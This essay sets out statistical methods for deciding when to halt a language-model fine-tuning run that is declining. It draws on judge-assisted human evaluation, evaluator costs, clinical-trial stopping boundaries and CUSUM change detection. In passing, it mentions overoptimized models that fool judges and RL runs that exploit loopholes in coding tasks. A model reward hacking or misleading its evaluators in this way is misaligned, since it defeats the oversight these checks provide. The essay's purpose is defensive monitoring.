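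An even simpler way to use the judge is to sort the comparisons into bins by judge score, have people label the same fraction of each bin, and average the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on existing sets of human judgments. Binning cut the squared error by 7–14% on Chatbot Arena preferences and by 30–38% on another preference set, HelpSteer3, compared with sampling without bins. On judgments of whether cited sources supported an answer, it more than halved the error for at least 10 of 19 systems. With ten bins, adding even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1–5% of the error. Bins can also be too fine. In one HelpSteer3 test with only 100 labels, five bins per group did better than ten.

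The same experiments show the risk of concentrating human labels where the judge's confidence is low. For one question-answering system, the judge rated the answers in its top bin as almost certainly supported, so the allocation rule cut the human labels there from 25 to five. Only 77% of those answers were supported, and the squared error of the final estimate rose by 72%. An overoptimized model may well produce answers that the judge overrates in this way, so sampling every bin at the same rate is safer.

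The saving can also shrink during the run. If the judge's agreement with people falls, a sample that was large enough at the first check may be too small at the fourth. The team should recalculate the correlation at each check and budget for a low one. It also shouldn't use the training reward model as the judge. These precautions don't help if the human evaluators are fooled.

### What judgments cost

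Advertised hourly pay varies widely. Contracting platform Mercor's guide *AI Trainer Salary* lists $12–25 for entry-level work, including rating chatbot answers. On 5 December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gave a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates for all kinds of AI training work. The board's page for programmers, *AI Training Coding Jobs*, showed a median of $60, and *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $90 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. Platform medians for law, medicine and finance ran from $24 to $300. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering $400 to civil rights attorneys.

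According to the research firm Sacra, contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend, so the buyer pays roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times the evaluator's wage. The table uses a multiplier of 1.5, and its minutes per comparison are assumptions.

| Evaluator | Time per comparison | Hourly pay | Price of 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rater | 10 minutes | $20 | $5,000 |
| Programmer | 20 minutes | $60 | $30,000 |
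| Mathematician or scientist | 30 minutes | $90 | $67,500 |
| Civil rights attorney | 60 minutes | $400 | $600,000 |

With general raters, the five checks in the example run cost $25,000. If each comparison took as much work as a GDPval assessment, which costs $86 in wages, a single check would cost about $129,000.

An expert who judges several answers to the same task only has to learn the task once. Mercor advertised a pilot, *Business Domain Expert*, that pays each expert $60–80 an hour to complete a task and then rank five AI attempts at it. A ranking of five contains ten pairwise comparisons, but they share a prompt and a judge, so they provide far less information than ten independent comparisons.

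### How far apart to space the checks

Frequent checks cost more, while infrequent ones let a damaged model train for longer. Let c be the cost of a check, r the rate per hour at which declines begin, w the money wasted by each hour of training after a decline starts, and T the hours between checks. Checking costs c/T per hour. A decline is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it runs for T/2 hours before the next one, which wastes rwT/2 per hour of the run. The total is

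cost per hour = c/T + rwT/2

Its slope, −c/T² + rw/2, is zero at the best interval:

T* = √(2c / (rw))

With a $5,000 check, $10,000 an hour of wasted training and one decline per 100 hours on average, T* is 10 hours.

| Hours between checks | Checking, per hour | Expected waste, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $2,000 | $125 | $2,125 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $250 | $1,250 |
| 10 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
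| 20 | $250 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| 40 | $125 | $2,000 | $2,125 |

Nobody knows r accurately in advance, but the best interval depends on the square root of r, so a wrong guess matters less. If the true rate is four times the team's guess, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. More expensive evaluators make the best interval longer, about 24 hours at $30,000 a check. If declines become more likely late in training, the checks should get closer together.

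The rule assumes that the first check after a decline begins will detect it. If each check catches the decline only with probability q, independently of the others, the average delay grows from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T* = √( c / (rw(1/q − 1/2)) )

With q = 0.8 this is about 8 hours instead of 10. Real declines are often gradual, so no single value of q describes them well, because q starts low and rises as the damage grows. Adding checks also requires a stricter threshold at each one, which means more comparisons are needed to keep the same power.

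### Waiting for the results

This section has so far assumed that results arrive instantly, but people need time to read. A thousand ten-minute comparisons take 167 hours of work, which 30 raters could finish in a working day. At GDPval's 109 minutes per comparison, the same thousand would take 100 experts about 18 hours each, which is more than two working days, not counting the time to review disputed cases.

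Evaluators can sometimes be recruited quickly. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网 [Ifeng], 2026) follows a Mercor contractor who received an offer on a Sunday evening for a project whose briefing started 45 minutes after she signed. Tasks on her previous project took several hours each and then went to reviewers, but that project stopped without warning two days after she joined. A team that needs the same evaluators at every check should book them for the whole run.

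If results take D hours and training continues in the meantime, the average detection delay is T/2 + D, and the wait adds rwD to the hourly cost. The wait doesn't change the best interval, but with the figures above and D = 24, it adds $2,400 an hour, compared with $1,000 for the checks and the delay between them. Halving the wait would save an average of $60,000 over a 50-hour run, more than double the price of all five checks. Paying raters extra for a quick turnaround is therefore likely to be worth more than adjusting the interval.

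The alternative is to pause training until the results arrive. With checks every 10 hours, there is about a 10% chance that a decline has begun since the last one. Continuing to train for 24 hours wastes an average of 0.10 × 24 × $10,000 = $24,000. Pausing wastes $240,000 if the hardware sits idle. On cost alone, the team should pause only if doing so costs less than 10% of the normal hourly rate, perhaps because another project can use the machines. Otherwise, it should keep training and save every checkpoint.

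That calculation includes only wasted computation. If the model is learning from live users or using tools that act on real systems, a damaged checkpoint can do harm that restoring a saved copy won't undo. In that case the team should pause training, or at least disconnect the model from those users and systems until the results arrive.

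## Setting a boundary for harm across repeated checks

After collecting its comparisons, a team must still decide how bad a result has to be to halt the run. The example run used a cut-off with a 1% false alarm rate at each of its five checks, which kept the rate for the whole run below 5%. Trial statisticians have developed several other ways to divide that 5% among the checks, and some detect early harm much faster than others.

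### Why repeated tests raise the false alarm rate

A result is significant in a two-sided 5% test when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from no difference, in either direction. This distance, measured in standard errors, is the *z-score*. If two treatments are equally good, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is a significant result when there is no real difference. The chance of at least one false alarm in five independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

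Trials have a smaller problem, because each analysis adds new patients to the old ones. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give 14.2% for five equally spaced tests on accumulating data. The fifth test shares four-fifths of its data with the fourth, so if the fourth result was unremarkable, the fifth probably will be too. In general, the z-scores from two analyses have a correlation of √(s/t), where s is the amount of data at the earlier analysis and t is the amount at the later one. The correlation between the fourth and fifth of five checks is 0.89.

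| Number of 5% tests | False alarm rate, accumulating data | False alarm rate, independent data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

With an unlimited number of tests, a false alarm becomes certain in both columns. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) gives a false alarm rate of "nearly 19%" for five analyses, but this is probably a slip, since it matches the figure for ten. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) quotes nearly 20% for ten.

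Either column can apply to fine-tuning. If each check compares only the current checkpoint's new answers with the reference, on new prompts, the five tests are independent. If the team pools all its comparisons since the start of the run, the tests overlap as they do in a trial, though pooling assumes that the model hasn't changed between checks. A halting rule reacts only to falls, so it needs one-sided tests. Five independent one-sided tests at the 5% level again have a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm. At the 1% level, as in the example run, the chance is 4.9%.

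### Three classical boundaries

The table shows three boundaries for five equally spaced analyses at a two-sided 5% significance level. Each cell gives the z-score that stops the trial and, in brackets, the pooled win rate at which the example run would halt. Half of the 5% is allocated to the upper boundary, so the false alarm rate for harm is about 2.5%.

| Comparisons so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
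|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.41 (46.2%) | 4.56 (42.8%) | 3 (45.3%) |
| 2,000 | 2.41 (47.3%) | 3.23 (46.4%) | 3 (46.6%) |
| 3,000 | 2.41 (47.8%) | 2.63 (47.6%) | 3 (47.3%) |
| 4,000 | 2.41 (48.1%) | 2.28 (48.2%) | 3 (47.6%) |
| 5,000 | 2.41 (48.3%) | 2.04 (48.6%) | 1.96 (48.6%) |

Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, argued that it was unethical to fix a trial's size in advance and ignore the results until the end. He proposed testing after each equal-sized group of patients, using the same threshold each time, set so that the chance of ever crossing it is 5% when the treatments are equal. The threshold is 2.41, but would have to be 2.57 if the tests were independent.

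The last row shows the drawback for drug developers. A trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 would have succeeded without monitoring, but it fails under Pocock's rule. To make up for this, the trial needs more patients. In an example from the University of Washington slides, with four analyses and 90% power, a trial needs 165 patients per group without monitoring, 168 with an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary and 195 with a Pocock type. According to the slides, Pocock advises against using his own procedure.

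O'Brien and Fleming's threshold at check k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k). In the example run, this threshold halts training if, at any check, the current model's wins are at least 72 short of half the comparisons so far. A shortfall of 72 is very large after 1,000 comparisons (428 wins) but modest after 5,000 (2,428 wins), so the threshold starts high and ends near 1.96.

The Haybittle-Peto boundary stays at about 3 until the final analysis, which uses the ordinary 1.96. Some versions use 3.5, or a p-value of 0.001. This pushes the overall error slightly above 5%. A team can prevent that by subtracting the error used at the interim checks from the final test's allowance, even if the checks are unevenly spaced. *Balanced crystalloids versus saline in the intensive care unit* (Semler, Self and colleagues, 2017) used this boundary for a trial of about 14,000 patients because it allowed the final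 test to stay at 5%. Stopping also required a difference of at least 2.6 percentage points, so that a tiny effect could not end the trial.

The sudden drop at the end can make the rule halt a run just after the model's best check. Suppose the current model is 92 wins short of half after 4,000 comparisons. The z-score is −2.91, so training continues. The model then wins 522 of the last 1,000 comparisons, which cuts the shortfall to 70. The z-score rises to −1.98, but the rule now halts the run. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary has the steepest descent that avoids this.

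### Moving or adding a check

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's methods require the number of checks in advance and assume equal spacing. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial of 1978–81 showed how awkward these requirements are. DeMets and Lan (1994) recount in *Interim Analysis* that the trial's board planned seven meetings with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary and stopped the trial after the sixth, when the z-score was 2.82 and the boundary was 2.23. But the board met by the calendar, so the number of deaths between meetings varied. Statisticians also asked what boundary would have applied if the board had wanted an extra meeting a month later.

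Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, gave the answer. Instead of fixing the thresholds, the team fixes an *error-spending function*, α*(t). This is the total false alarm probability that the rule may have used by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. It starts at zero and reaches the full error rate α at t = 1. At each check, the team chooses the threshold so that, if there is no true difference, the probability of crossing for the first time at that check is

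α*(t now) − α*(t at the previous check)

The calculation uses only past and present checks, so the team doesn't need to know how many are still to come. Lan and DeMets offered three functions for a one-sided test:

O'Brien-Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2} / √t)

Pocock type: α*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Uniform: α*(t) = αt

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z_{α/2} is the value it exceeds with probability α/2. For α = 5% and five equally spaced checks on accumulating data, the functions spend the error as follows, with the resulting thresholds in brackets.

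| Share of data | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% (4.23) | 1.5% (2.18) | 1% (2.33) |
| 40% | 0.2% (2.89) | 2.6% (2.14) | 2% (2.22) |
| 60% | 1.1% (2.30) | 3.5% (2.11) | 3% (2.12) |
| 80% | 2.8% (1.96) | 4.3% (2.09) | 4% (2.03) |
| 100% | 5% (1.74) | 5% (2.07) | 5% (1.96) |

An example from the University of Washington slides shows how the method handles irregular timing. A trial with 200 expected deaths uses the O'Brien-Fleming type with α = 2.5%. Its board first meets after 58 deaths (t = 0.29), when the function allows an error of 0.003%, so the threshold is 4.00. By the next meeting, after 110 deaths, the allowed error has grown to 0.25% and the threshold has fallen to 2.81. The final threshold is 1.97. Every threshold after the first requires numerical integration, which software such as the University of Wisconsin's *Programs for Computing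 Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* can do.

When each check stands alone, as in the example run, a team can calculate the thresholds by hand. Suppose it spends 5% evenly over the planned training steps. Each of the five checks gets 1%, which sets its threshold at 2.33. After the second check, 40% of the way through, the answers start to look strange, so the team adds a check at 50%. That check gets 0.5%, which raises its threshold to 2.58, and the planned check at 60% gets the other 0.5%. Later the evaluators are busy, and the planned check at 80% slips to 90%. It gets 1.5% and a threshold of 2.17, leaving 0.5% for the last check. The total is still 5%. With 1,000 comparisons per check, the checks at 50% and 60% each catch a fall to a 45% win rate 72% of the time, instead of the 80% expected without the extra check.

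If each check stands alone and uses new prompts, a team can add checks whenever results look bad. Whatever the earlier results were, each new check can raise a false alarm only with its assigned probability, and those probabilities can't add up to more than 5%. For accumulating data, Lan and DeMets's method assumes that the timing of checks doesn't depend on the results. DeMets and Lan report that even more than doubling the frequency of checks in response to a strong trend barely changes the overall error rate with the usual spending functions, though deliberately abusing a spending function can double it. The team can't change the spending function after seeing results. Similarly, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from ICH, the body that harmonises drug regulation internationally, requires sponsors to set in advance their criteria for stopping early for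 benefit.

### CAST

Statisticians developed these boundaries mainly to decide when there was enough evidence that a treatment worked. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a monitoring board had to use one to decide whether there was enough evidence that a treatment was harmful.

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors were prescribing the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, assuming this would save lives. Some thought it unethical to withhold the drugs. DeMets and Friedman describe in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* how the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set out to test the assumption for these two drugs and a third, moricizine.

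Patients first took one or more of the drugs in a run-in period. Those whose irregular beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient who received it in the main trial.

The investigators planned for 4,400 patients and 90% power to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. They proposed a one-sided 5% test for benefit, because demonstrating harm was not their main aim and they doubted that a board would let a trial run long enough to prove it. The board tightened the test for benefit to 2.5% and added a boundary for harm at the same level. It called the harm boundary advisory, so that members could use their judgment, and did not expect to need it. The University of Washington slides give the spending function for each side:

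α*(t) = 0.0125t before the end, and 0.025 at the end

Half the error was thus available at a steady rate during the trial, and the other half only at the final analysis.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, labelled Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. These 22 events were about 5% of the 425 the investigators expected. The z-score was −3.43, beyond the boundary of −3.22 that the spending function gives at that point. The board left the codes sealed and took no action. According to the slides, no boundary was yet in place, but DeMets and Friedman write that it was in place before the meeting. They add that some events had not yet reached the database. With those included, the count would have been 22 on Y and 10 on X, which would not have crossed the boundary.

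The trend got worse over the winter. By the board's meeting in April 1989 there had been 48 events, 35 of them on Drug Y, and the board now knew that Y was the active treatment. Because the placebo group was healthier than expected, the investigators had cut the expected total to 300 events, so 16% of them had occurred. The z-score was −3.22, past the boundary of −2.97. The board checked for mislabelled pills and faulty randomisation and found no sign of either. It recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on those two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%).

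The shape of the spending function probably saved lives, because an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary would have stood at about 5.5 standard errors in April 1989, far beyond the trial's results at that point. If deaths had continued in the same proportions, the trial would have crossed such a boundary only after roughly 75 to 85 events instead of 48. The board could have stopped earlier, since its boundary was advisory, but it would have had to overrule its own plan when most doctors believed in the drugs.

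The board had seen a slight trend in favour of moricizine, so the trial continued with that drug alone. This time the board allowed a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit, and the investigators added a placebo group to the two-week run-in. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine during the run-in, compared with three on placebo. The board stopped the trial, partly because the main study was by then also unlikely to show a benefit.

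### How much evidence of harm is enough

The second CAST plan required weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, as DeMets and colleagues recommend when a new treatment is compared with an established one. Their example is MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in heart failure, where doctors feared such drugs might be dangerous. Stopping early for benefit required a z-score of 3.5, while stopping for harm required only −2.6 at first and −2.3 by the end. Metoprolol reduced deaths, and the trial crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through.

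The difference exists because a claim of benefit has to persuade doctors and regulators to accept a drug for people outside the trial, so it must hold up to criticism. If an experimental drug looks harmful, nobody needs to prove that it is, because patients can stop taking it. The argument is weaker when doctors already prescribe the drug. In VEST, a trial of the heart-failure drug vesnarinone, the board let the trial continue after a benefit had become very unlikely, because a small earlier trial had suggested that the drug halved mortality. VEST settled the question, but with 292 deaths on the higher dose and 242 on placebo.

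Stopping at the first bad sign can also be a mistake. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, deaths on the drug were two standard errors above those on placebo. The board let the trial continue, and the final results in 16,000 patients showed 15% fewer deaths on atenolol. In HERS, a trial of hormone replacement in women who had had a heart attack, the risk of heart disease on treatment was 1.8 times the risk on placebo after one year but about the same after four. DeMets and colleagues warn that a board rarely gets a second chance, because stopping by mistake can permanently ruin a good treatment's reputation.

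A fine-tuning team can resume from a checkpoint if it stops by mistake, and it doesn't have to convince doctors of its results. Both points favour a looser boundary for harm than clinical trials use, so that the team stops on weaker evidence. Because the team isn't testing for a benefit, it can also use the whole 5% false-positive rate for harm.

The boundary should also be able to react early. Suppose the true win rate has already dropped to 45% at the example run's first check, which is 3.16 standard errors below 50%. This is how often each rule would halt the run:

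| Rule at the first check | Threshold | Chance of halting |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming, 2.5% for harm | 4.56 | 8% |
| Haybittle-Peto | 3 | 56% |
| Uniform spending, 2.5% for harm | 2.58 | 72% |
| Pocock, 2.5% for harm | 2.41 | 77% |
| Uniform spending, 5% for harm | 2.33 | 80% |

Trial statisticians like O'Brien-Fleming boundaries because early patients may be unrepresentative and the final test loses almost no power. A halting rule has no final test of benefit to protect, so most of that advantage disappears. Lan and DeMets found the O'Brien-Fleming type very conservative early on and suggested capping the threshold at 3.5, but even with that cap, the rule would catch this fall only 37% of the time. Uniform spending is a better default. For stand-alone checks at equal intervals, it gives the same threshold every time, which is also easy to explain to the people who have to follow it.

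### Setting the error rate from costs

The 5% itself is only a convention. A company can often do better by asking what each mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of halting a healthy run and M the cost of continuing one that has declined. If the probability of a decline, given everything the team knows, is p, then halting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and continuing has an expected cost of pM. Halting is cheaper when

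p > F / (F + M)

If a needless halt costs $50,000 and a missed decline costs $500,000, halting has the lower expected cost once the probability of a decline passes 50/550, or about 9%. The team should therefore halt above that threshold, even if the run is probably fine.

This p is not a p-value. It also depends on how likely a decline was before anyone looked at the results. Suppose for simplicity that the current model is either as good as the reference or has fallen to a 45% win rate. With 1,000 comparisons, a result x standard errors below 50% is e^(3.16x − 5) times as likely after a fall as without one. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier odds of a decline by this factor gives the new odds. Halting pays when the new odds exceed F/M, here 0.1, so the threshold is

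x = [5 + ln(0.1 / earlier odds)] / 3.16

| Probability of a decline before the check | Threshold | Halt below a win rate of | False alarms per check | False alarms over five checks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.31 | 46.4% | 1.1% | 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 2.08 | 46.7% | 1.9% | 9% | 86% |
| 10% | 1.55 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 27% | 95% |
| 30% | 1.12 | 48.2% | 13% | 50% | 98% |

At these costs, the conventional 5% false-alarm rate makes sense only if the team expects about one check in a hundred to find a decline. In the earlier example on spacing the checks, the chance was about one in ten, and the best rule would then raise a false alarm in more than a quarter of healthy runs. That rate would be unacceptable in a drug trial, where a mistaken closure is usually permanent.

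The answer is sensitive to the two costs, and both are easy to get wrong. The $500,000 loss applies when nothing will catch the decline later, such as at the last check before release. In the middle of a run, the next check will probably catch it. If that check is 10 hours away and training costs $10,000 an hour, waiting wastes about $100,000, so halting is worthwhile only if the probability of a real decline is above 33%. With a 10% prior probability, the threshold rises to 2.06 and the false alarm rate over five checks drops to about 10%. A sensible plan may therefore require stronger evidence to halt in mid-run than at the last check. The $50,000 for a needless halt covers only five hours of idle hardware at the same hourly rate. If clearing a false alarm takes a day, a needless halt costs about $240,000, and the break-even probability is 32% even against a $500,000 loss.

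The formula also leaves out how staff respond to false halts. If halts are often false, staff will learn to ignore the rule or look for reasons to override it. With the threshold at 1.55 and a 10% chance of a decline at each check, about 63% of halts are genuine, which most engineers would probably accept. But if the team has overestimated the risk and the true chance is 1%, only about one halt in seven is genuine. A rule with 95% power that staff obey half the time catches 47% of declines, far fewer than the 80% caught by a stricter rule that they always obey.

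A team can avoid most false halts by checking again after a first crossing. If the result is worse than −1.55, evaluators judge another 1,000 comparisons on new prompts, and the run halts only if that result is also worse than −1.55. This lowers the chance of a false halt from 6.1% to 0.4% at each check, or under 2% over the whole run, while a fall to 45% still leads to a halt about 90% of the time. With general raters, the second batch costs $5,000, but a healthy run needs one after about 6% of its checks, so the average cost is roughly $300 a check. The main drawback is the extra wait for the evaluators.

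## Testing a model that keeps changing

The stopping boundaries used in clinical trials assume that the treatment stays the same. The first and last patients take the same drug, so each new result adds to the evidence about that drug. Training breaks this assumption because each check tests a different model. The 1,000 comparisons from the first check were made with weights that the algorithm has since changed hundreds of times.

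### What pooling hides

Suppose the example run uses the starting model as its reference, and the current checkpoint wins 52%, 55%, 56%, 51% and 46% of its comparisons at the five checks. The pooled win rate is 2,600 out of 5,000, or 52%. With a standard error of 0.71 points, that is 2.8 standard errors above 50%, so anyone using a trial boundary would conclude that training had helped.

The current model is worse than the one the team started with. Its 46% is 2.5 standard errors below 50%, and an equally good model would score that low only about 0.6% of the time. The pooled figure is still 52% because it includes the early gains. It averages five checkpoints, but the team can release only one of them. The pooled result would have crossed a threshold of 1.96 at the last check only if the current model had won 290 or fewer of its latest 1,000 comparisons.

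The closest parallel in biostatistics is software that its maker keeps updating. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules a regulator could use to approve successive versions of a diagnostic program. In one simulation, versions alternated between losing 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity while gaining 1.25 points of specificity, and the reverse. Comparing each version only with the last approved one led to biocreep, as it does with drugs. In another simulation, the versions improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing each version only with the original did worst in that simulation, and behaved much like approving everything, because the original was so easy to beat. The rules that worked well required each version to be acceptable compared with every previously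 approved version.

Feng and colleagues also warn that trial boundaries lose their error guarantee when conditions change over time. If the ranking of the models stays the same, a statistician can restore the guarantee by testing each period separately and combining the results. If the ranking keeps changing, old data are of little use for judging the current ranking, and they recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before using their methods. An overoptimizing run fails that check because the current model's rank against the reference changes.

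### Fresh tests and moving windows

The simplest approach is to ignore data from earlier checks. The example run already does this, and halts if the current model wins 463 or fewer of a check's 1,000 comparisons. In the run above, the fifth check would trigger a halt.

Factories have used this method, known as the *Shewhart chart*, for about a century. According to Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, it has the best possible chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, for a given rate of false alarms. However, it does not accumulate evidence of small, lasting falls across checks. If the true win rate drops to 48% and stays there, each check has only a 14% chance of halting the run, and three checks have a 37% chance between them. The method also suits short runs better than long ones. Dividing the 5% false alarm rate among 50 checks leaves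 0.1% for each, which raises the threshold to 3.09. A single check then has a 53% chance of catching a fall in the win rate to 45%, down from 80%.

A moving window keeps some of the old evidence. The team pools the latest two checks, which gives 2,000 comparisons and a standard error of 1.1 points. With a threshold of 2.28 (and the first check tested alone), the false alarm rate over five checks is about 4.8%. The window helps detect small falls, but half its data come from the previous model. After the fifth check above, the window contains results of 51% and 46%, which average 48.5%. Training continues because this is only 1.3 standard errors below 50%. A weighted average that gives older checks progressively less weight is a smoother version of the same compromise.

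### Page's CUSUM

Both methods fix in advance how far back to look, although nobody knows when a decline will begin. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, and noted the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited one. As in Ye and Benton's runs, the timing varied considerably between repeats of the same recipe. When they used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median step for five more, the average error was 24%. Exploiting a loophole is not quite the same as losing true performance, but the start of a decline is probably also hard to predict from five earlier runs.

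*Change-point detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Observations follow one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms before it. The standard tool is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change-point methods for monitoring language models after release, and they need little adaptation for use during training.

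Let x be the number of standard errors by which the latest win rate falls short of 50%, negative if the model won more than half. The running score S starts at zero, and after each check the team updates it:

S = max(0, previous S + x − κ)

The run halts when S reaches a threshold h. The constant κ is an allowance for ordinary bad luck, which pulls S back towards zero as long as nothing is wrong. Once the true shortfall exceeds κ, S tends to climb. The maximum keeps S from dropping below zero, however well the early checkpoints did, so a decline does not have to offset earlier gains before it shows.

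Teams usually set κ to half the fall they most want to catch (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Setting κ = 1 targets a fall of two standard errors, to a win rate of about 46.8%. With h = 1.5, the false alarm rate over five checks is 4.7%. One standard error is about 16 wins in 1,000, so the rule is easy to run by hand. At each check, the team adds the number of wins short of 500 to a running total, subtracts 16, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and halts fine-tuning if it reaches 24.

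| Check | Wins, first run | S | Wins, second run | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 0 | 490 | 0 |
| 2 | 550 | 0 | 480 | 4 |
| 3 | 560 | 0 | 475 | 13 |
| 4 | 510 | 0 | 470 | 27: halt |
| 5 | 460 | 24: halt | | |

The CUSUM only just catches the first run, which pooling got wrong. In the second run, no single check is bad enough to fail a fresh test, but the shortfalls add up and the CUSUM halts the run at the fourth check.

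There is no simple formula for the threshold h. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) applies the CUSUM to complications in Bavarian hospitals and finds h by simulation. A team can generate many sequences of the planned length in which nothing changes, record the highest score in each, and set h to the value that only 5% of them exceed. The paper also gives weights for single outcomes. For a fall from 50% to 45%, each loss adds log(0.55/0.50) = 0.095 to the score and each win adds log(0.45/0.50) = −0.105. With those weights, a team can update the score as each comparison arrives instead of waiting for the batch, but it then needs a new simulation to set h.

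For monitoring with no planned end, statisticians usually quote the *average time to a false alarm*. It is 100 checks for the fresh test in the example run and about 94 for this CUSUM. Hubig and colleagues avoid the measure because waiting times are so skewed that an average is hard to interpret. A run of known length is better described by its total false alarm rate, but the average is useful for a run that may go on indefinitely. (So are e-processes, running measures of evidence that stay valid however often the team looks.)

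The average also appears in the main theorem of the field. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become rare, no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than Page's. Xie and colleagues give the size of that delay:

average delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / D

D is again a KL divergence, but here it measures how much the evaluation results differ before and after the change. For one check, it is half the square of the fall, measured in standard errors. For a fall to 45%, D is 5.0, so the delay is ln(94)/5.0, or about one check. For a fall to 48%, D is 0.8 and the delay is nearly six checks, longer than the whole run. These figures are rough, since the theorem describes a limit and assumes that κ suits the fall. But they do show that the example run needs more comparisons, not just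 a different rule, to detect a two-point fall reliably.

### Halting after successive declines

Many engineers would use a much simpler rule and stop when the score has dropped k times in a row. With k = 2, the run halts if each of the last two checks scored lower than the check before it. The rule needs no reference model, standard error or threshold.

The next table compares it with the others on the example run. In the flat run, the current model is always as good as the reference. In the sharp fall, the true win rate is 50% at the first two checks and 45% at the last three. In the slow fall, the true win rate drops by one percentage point per check, from 50% to 46%. The delay covers only sharp-fall runs that halt, and assumes checks 10 hours apart with immediate results.

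| Rule | False alarms, flat run | Sharp fall: caught at check 3 | Sharp fall: caught by check 5 | Average delay | Slow fall: caught by check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test at each check | 4.9% | 80% | 99% | 7.3 hours | 77% |
| Window of two checks | 4.8% | 48% | over 99% | 10.3 hours | 86% |
| CUSUM | 4.7% | 77% | over 99% | 7.5 hours | 88% |
| Two successive declines | 42% | 49% | 74% | 8.5 hours | 75% |

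The CUSUM is the best default. It scores three points lower than the fresh test on the sharp fall at check 3 but 11 points higher on the slow fall. Counting declines does worse than the CUSUM in every column, even though it raises about nine times as many false alarms.

The rule does poorly on the sharp fall because it responds to continuing decline rather than a lower level of performance. With a noise-free evaluation, the scores would be 50, 50, 45, 45 and 45, which is only one decline, so the run would never halt. An alarm after a sharp fall therefore happens only if noise produces a second drop. Requiring three declines cuts the false alarms to 7.5%, but also cuts the share of sharp falls caught to 32%.

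Hospitals have tried similar rules on their quality charts. Anhøj and Olesen (2014), in *Run Charts Revisited*, simulated a trend rule that is triggered by an unusually long series of rises or falls, with the required length set to keep false alarms below 5%. When they added a steady drift of 0.3 standard deviations per measurement, only about 20% of charts with 100 measurements triggered the rule. A rule based on a long stretch on one side of the median caught almost every case within 20 measurements. Anhøj and Olesen called the trend rule "virtually useless" for detecting drift and recommended abandoning it.

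One advantage of halting after two successive declines is that the rule can react while the model is still better than the reference. If the true win rates were 52%, 55%, 56%, 51% and 46%, it would halt 98% of runs by the fifth check, and about a third at the fourth. The fresh test would halt 58% at the fifth check, the CUSUM 52%, the window 17% and the pooled test practically none. The remedy is to run the CUSUM against the second reference checkpoint instead of the starting model, so that the drop from 56% to 46% counts fully or almost fully.

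### EvalStop

The most thorough test of a successive-decline rule for fine-tuning is a simulation in *EvalStop*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026). They consider a cloud platform that runs fine-tuning jobs for many customers on shared hardware. Because people can't watch every job, they propose that the platform's scheduler stop a job after k successive falls in its evaluation score, keep the best checkpoint and give the processors to the next customer. For reinforcement learning jobs, they set k = 2.

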